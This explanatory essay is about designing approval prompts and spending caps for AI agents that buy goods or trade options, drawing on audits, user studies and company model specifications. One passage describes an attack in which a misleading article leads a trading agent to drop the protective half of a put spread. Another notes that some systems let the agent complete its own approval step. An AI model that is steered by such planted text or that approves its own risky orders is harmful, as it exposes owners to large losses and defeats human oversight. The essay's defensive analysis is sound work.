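The worst-case loss alone can't distinguish a reckless order from a routine one, and adding a probability solves this only if the probability is reliable. For options trades, the maximum loss can be calculated from the terms of the order alone, but the "probability of profit" comes from a pricing model, so Wang and Saxena list it among the numbers a person can't check by eye. None of the 26 systems they scored checks its market data against a second source.

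A prompt that shows only the chance of a loss can also make the trade with the larger worst-case loss look safer. The put spread that can lose $400 loses money if the share ends below $99. Without the protective put, the trader collects more at the start and loses money only if the share ends below $97.50, but can lose up to $9,750.

Showing the expected loss suits someone who approves many small, similar orders, since over time their average loss per order will be close to that figure. It is a poor guide to rare disasters, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $112,000 has an expected loss of only $112.

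Showing the loss as a share of the account helps a person see whether they can afford it. A $2,400 loss is 12 percent of a $20,000 balance but 80 percent of a $3,000 one, and the owner of the smaller account has much more reason to refuse. But the software would need access to the balance, and a percentage can look like jargon, as "price impact" did on Aave's screen.

The closest evidence is the EU test of investment documents, where fewer than a quarter of readers could use the likelihoods they saw, which is a reason to add numbers sparingly. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, has proposed a standard requiring AI finance products to give the main uncertainties and at least one alternative with a recommendation. A stock phrase such as "results may vary" wouldn't be enough. The standard is an opinion about good practice and doesn't settle which number to show.

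A sensible default is to show the worst-case loss in dollars, and to include its likelihood only when that comes from records the agent can't alter. The display could state the likelihood as a plain fact, such as "2 of this supplier's last 100 orders never arrived".

### When the loss is unlimited or unknown

For an uncovered call option, the prompt could show "no limit", an example of a large loss, or both. An example is easier to picture, but a person may mistake it for the maximum. Showing "No limit. If the share doubles, you lose about $10,000" avoids this mistake as long as "No limit" stays on the screen.

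Wang and Saxena want brokers to reject any agent order with an unbounded loss, so that the customer never sees this prompt. Brokers would allow uncovered selling only after a separate approval that the agent cannot grant. US brokers must already approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading, and Wang and Saxena suggest treating the agent as a separate party with its own, lower permission. For an ordinary customer, this seems better than any wording of the prompt, but it would block trades that a professional with offsetting positions wants.

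An unknown loss needs its own wording, because "no limit" would be false for most file deletions and readers could take a blank space to mean zero. The prompt can at least describe what will be lost. *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System, gives an example in which an agent asks to delete three groups of databases. The dialog warns that the data and automatic backups will also be deleted, that the deletion is permanent, and that other services still depend on two of the three groups. These warnings give a reader good reason to stop, even without a dollar figure. The guidance cites no user tests.

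Sometimes only part of the loss is known. If the leaking bottles could lead to claims from customers, "at least $2,400, plus any claims" is more accurate than either "$2,400" or "unknown". But a cautious designer could add "at least" to the loss shown for every purchase, and people would soon stop noticing it.

### Whether to show the total

An owner who approves five $2,400 orders in a morning has $12,000 at risk, though no single prompt shows more than $2,400. The Consumer Reports standard calls for listing each component of a transaction and the combined total before the user approves. A prompt could apply the same reasoning to separate actions by showing "This order: $2,400. All open orders: $12,000."

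The total shown in a prompt can be wrong if another request is pending. Suppose the owner wants no more than $5,000 at risk and has already committed $3,000. The agent sends two requests for $1,500 at almost the same time. Each prompt shows that approval would bring the total to $4,500, so the owner approves both, and the total reaches $6,000. The software can prevent this by reserving the money when the first prompt appears or by checking the total again at the moment of approval.

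Adding up the worst cases can also overstate the risk when one position protects another. If software treated the two halves of the put spread as separate trades, it would report a possible loss of $9,900 instead of $400.

When several requests arrive together, Cloudscape Design System recommends showing them one at a time, with buttons to approve or skip each. The total possible loss would have to stay visible on every page, or the person would lose track of it. But if it were always shown, a shop owner with $9,000 of ordinary stock on order would see that number even when approving a $40 purchase of tape, and would learn to ignore it. Showing the total only when an action takes it past a level the owner chose may work better, though the argument for this relies on how people's attention to other kinds of prompts fades.

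### Who calculates the figure

The AI model that proposes an action could also estimate the worst-case loss. For a purchase, it may have read the supplier's terms, and it can explain where the loss would come from. But if the model has misunderstood the order, it will probably get the loss wrong for the same reason, and hostile text can mislead it about both the order and the loss.

Text can mislead an agent without being false. In one attack that Wang and Saxena describe, an article calls the protective half of a put spread a drag on returns, which is true in a sense, and the agent drops that half. A filter that looks for lies or hidden instructions would find none. But the change is visible in the order, because the order's largest possible loss at expiry can be calculated exactly from its terms.

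They therefore recommend a confirmation with three properties. It should reach the customer through a channel the agent doesn't control, apply to one exact order, and show a maximum loss that the broker calculated. The tie to the order would be a digest, a short code that software computes from the order's contents and that changes if any detail changes. A broker could put this into practice as follows:

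1. The agent sends a proposed order to the broker.
2. The broker calculates the maximum loss for the whole order and for each part of it, and rejects the order if a loss is unbounded or above the account's cap.
3. The broker computes the digest and sends the order's details and maximum loss to an app on the customer's phone that the agent can't operate.
4. The customer approves, and the broker stores the approval with the digest.
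5. Before placing the trade, the broker computes the digest again. If the agent has since removed the protective put, the two codes differ and the broker refuses the order.

At the broker tastytrade, an agent first submits a trial order and receives a token, which it must return within 60 seconds to place the real order. The same agent makes both requests, so this check confirms only that they match. Seven of the 26 systems in the audit have an approval step that the agent can complete itself, that is off by default, or that a documented setting removes.

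Even a person who really checks an order can miss the risk if the maximum loss isn't shown, because an unprotected put looks like a routine order. Wang and Saxena conclude that such review limits how often an agent acts but not how much one order can lose. They based their advice on documents and reasoning about attacks, and didn't test the proposed confirmation on customers. The confirmation also can't show a customer whether the trade is a good idea.

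Shopping is harder because no broker is involved. A payment company could calculate the loss if sellers supplied their return terms in a standard form. Otherwise a model has to read the terms, and it should probably be a different model from the one doing the buying. Shimizu and colleagues tested something similar on simulated purchases where the product page didn't resolve the shopper's main concern, such as whether shoes run narrow. The buying agents' own assessments would have stopped 60 percent of these purchases, while a separate, cheaper model stopped all of them. The researchers had planted the gaps, so real pages would be harder to assess.

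### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Separate software can't cover every action, so it also matters how the model itself treats actions that could cause losses. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes how Claude should act and why. Under it, Claude should weigh possible harms, including financial ones, against an action's benefits. The weight of a harm depends partly on how probable and severe it is, whether it is reversible, and whether the person consented to the risk.

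Claude also shouldn't assume that being unhelpful is safe. If someone wants to take a risky but legal personal decision, Claude can express concern but should respect that the choice is theirs. In the bottle example, this suggests that Claude should point out the twelve-month commitment and then accept an informed decision to go ahead, because a large worst case alone wouldn't justify refusing.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is more specific about agents. It requires an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists its assumptions and a total budget of $4,000, and asks whether they are right. The budget is a limit on spending. It is also close to the worst-case loss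 if the bookings are nonrefundable, but the user would have to know they are nonrefundable to realize this.

If an instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants, may contain a mistake, or comes from an unclear source, the assistant should lean towards asking before any action that could do damage. It should also prefer steps that are easy to reverse. For instance, if the user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it offers to archive them instead. OpenAI warns against a scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, since they could get into the habit of confirming everything.

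OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a further revision in August 2026. They list no change to the rules for agents but mention some unspecified small edits.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is weaker than a guarantee. OpenAI's document also suggests recording the scope in a structured form with a field for the maximum cost. Software outside the model could then enforce that maximum, so the limit would not depend only on the model's behavior.

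### When the agent should ask

Most design guidance ties approval to whether an action can be undone. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system in which people and agents share a task, a model decides whether each action needs approval. The model is instructed to ask if the action is irreversible or potentially harmful, or if it is unsure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends a coloured marker on the prompt, with green for actions that are easy to undo, yellow for those that are hard to undo and red for irreversible ones. Cloudscape Design System reserves typed confirmation for irreversible actions, although typing added little in the FCA's investment trial.

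An amount threshold is easier to set, but its effect depends on which amount it uses. The table compares two rules on four invented orders from the kitchenware shop.

| Order | Price | Worst-case loss | Ask if the price is over $200 | Ask if the loss could exceed $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display shelf, returnable for a $20 fee | $600 | $20 | yes | no |
| Gift boxes, final sale | $150 | $150 | no | yes |
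| Label software, twelve-month contract | $45 a month | $540 | no | yes |
| Cheap knives from an unrated seller | $60 | $60 | no | no |

The rule based on loss prompts the owner about the contract and the final sale but avoids a prompt about the shelf. Neither rule triggers a prompt about the knives.

People seem wary of sellers with no ratings who offer steep, unexplained discounts. *Preference Is Not Permission*, by Shimizu and colleagues, collected 1,110 judgements from fifteen people on 270 cases, some of which involved such a seller. In 62 judgements of these cases, people refused the purchase 24 times, wanted the agent to ask 23 times and allowed it to buy automatically 15 times. The price was 12 percent of the shopper's stated ceiling, so a threshold based on amount would have let nearly all of these purchases through.

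The study is the most direct evidence on where people draw this line, though it used role-play and no real money. Even when every condition was favourable, people withheld permission to buy automatically in most judgements. Across all cases, they allowed automatic purchases in 25 percent of judgements for clothing and 50 percent for hotels. Shimizu and colleagues also cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

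On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the fifteen participants scored about 0.25. A single threshold for all customers would suit few of them, so the researchers tried learning each person's threshold from that person's own answers. After 30 to 40 answers, the typical model correctly predicted 79 percent of the remaining decisions about whether the agent could buy automatically.

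What the model learned about one type of product didn't carry over to the other. For the one participant who judged all 270 cases, when trained on decisions about clothing or hotels, it predicted 83 to 91 percent of decisions in the same category but only 31 or 32 percent in the other. A shop owner might have to teach the agent separately about stock, software and travel.

A product could learn from everyday approvals instead of asking 40 questions up front. This is risky if the owner approves without reading, because the agent would learn that nearly everything is allowed. Answers given calmly in advance seem a better source, even though Yan found that rules people wrote for themselves worked worse than approving each action.

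More caution also means more missed purchases. Shimizu and colleagues turned each participant's answers into a short written policy and gave it to sixteen AI models. In cases where the person hadn't allowed an automatic purchase, the rate at which the models made one fell by 35 percentage points on average. But the share of permitted automatic purchases that they failed to make rose from 15 to 36 percent. The researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to create the policies, so the result shows how well models follow a policy, not how well a policy would fit new decisions.

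When the agents were told to just buy the best match, the check by a separate model produced 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had asked every time. But it looked only at product information, so it would have let through a well-described item that the shopper couldn't return. Catching such items would require an additional check of the return terms. As in Zhou and colleagues' model, each extra prompt is worthwhile only if it catches enough mistakes to justify the interruption.

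Both *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and Cloudscape Design System advise never treating a lack of response as approval. Cloudscape also advises against preselecting the approve button on a risky prompt, since a stray press of Enter could then approve the action.

### Showing the loss or capping it

A person can ignore a displayed figure, as the Aave trader may have done, but a ceiling that software enforces works even when nobody reads it, provided it limits the right thing.

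Models respond to a spending limit in their instructions. When the price was 20 percent above the shopper's stated limit, the sixteen models in Shimizu and colleagues' tests went ahead in only 0.4 percent of cases. Below the limit, price made little difference. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the models went ahead in 91 to 99 percent of otherwise favourable cases, whether the item cost 12 or 90 percent of the limit. An agent given a $3,000 limit as a precaution may therefore treat a $2,700 order much like a $360 one.

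Nobody was trying to trick the models in those cases. Wang and Saxena point out that an agent's rules sit in the same text that an attacker may be able to write into, so they want limits in ordinary code that the model can't change. That code also has to run when an order is checked. An interface from the broker Webull includes limits on order size, but neither of the two functions that check options orders uses them. Four of the 13 systems that can reach an unbounded loss enforce a cap, but only on order size.

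Blocking orders can also lose money. Suppose the shop refuses any order that could lose more than $1,000, and ten orders in a season exceed that limit. Eight are good deals that would each save $40, and two are harmful and would each lose $1,500. If the owner had been shown the worst-case loss but left to decide, they would have approved all eight good orders and one of the harmful ones. The limit then saves $1,500 and gives up $320, so it is clearly worth having. If each good order were worth $400, because it was stock for the holidays, the limit would give up $3,200 to save $1,500.

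The owner can keep most of the benefit by raising the ceiling for a particular order on a settings page the agent can't reach. Aave chose a version of this for its swaps. Making the exception should be a little inconvenient, so that the owner doesn't do it without thinking.

A ceiling on each action needs to be paired with a ceiling on the total. Mohammadi's simulation used a shared budget for this, but the budget blocked most of the extra purchases during a rush.

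A separate account for the agent is a simple way to cap the total. Wang and Saxena recommend one for trading, with no access to the owner's main account and a limit that also covers borrowed money. For the shop, a prepaid card holding $3,000 would limit what a supplier could charge, but not what the shop owes under a contract.

Ceilings also miss a slow decline in the agent's choices. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) observe in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that fixed trading rules restrict what a system may do but can't detect a change in how it makes decisions. An agent that starts paying 5 percent too much for everything could stay under each limit for years. Aldridge and Krawciw propose tracking the quality of decisions over time, and they tested the idea on synthetic data. No approval prompt would replace this tracking, because each overpriced order looks normal on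 its own.

### The same order in three prompts

The differences are easiest to see on the twelve-month bottle order. The supplier's name and the sales figures here are invented. The first version describes only the action:

> Buy 200 insulated bottles from Northgate Supply?
>
> $2,400, card ending 4417
>
> Refuse / Approve

The owner can judge whether the item, quantity, supplier and first payment are right. They can't discover the commitment, however carefully they read.

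The second version adds the worst case:

> Buy 200 insulated bottles from Northgate Supply?
>
> $2,400, card ending 4417
>
> You could lose up to $28,800.
>
> Refuse / Approve

Now the owner can see that the possible loss is twelve times the price, which is odd, and can compare it with what the shop can afford. But they can't tell whether $28,800 is the total of a series of monthly bills, a remote possibility or a mistake, so the sensible response is to refuse or investigate. An owner who wanted a year's supply might turn down a good contract.

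The third version explains the figure:

> Buy 200 insulated bottles from Northgate Supply every month for 12 months?
>
> $2,400 a month, card ending 4417. You will owe $28,800 in total and can't cancel.
>
> You could lose up to $28,800 if you can't return or resell any bottles. This doesn't count claims from customers.
>
> You sold fewer than 200 bottles in 9 of the past 12 months. At last year's average of 150 a month, you would have 600 left over.
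>
> Your $3,000 limit applies to each payment, so it won't stop this order.
>
> Refuse / Change order / Approve

The owner can now see that the $28,800 bill is certain but that losing all of it is only a possibility. They can use the sales record to judge the likely loss. If a clearance buyer takes the 600 spare bottles at $8 each, the shop loses $2,400, a twelfth of the worst case. The owner also learns that the spending limit they had relied on doesn't apply. The third button, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends, lets them ask for a single delivery or a smaller one.

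The long prompt takes about half a minute to read, and an owner who had to read it for every box of tape would stop reading. The short prompt is enough for a $40 order that the shop can return for free. The long one makes sense when the worst-case loss is far above the price, or when a limit the owner set won't work. Someone would still have to test whether people read it. The sales record should come from the shop's own software and the contract terms from the supplier's signed order, not from the agent's summary.
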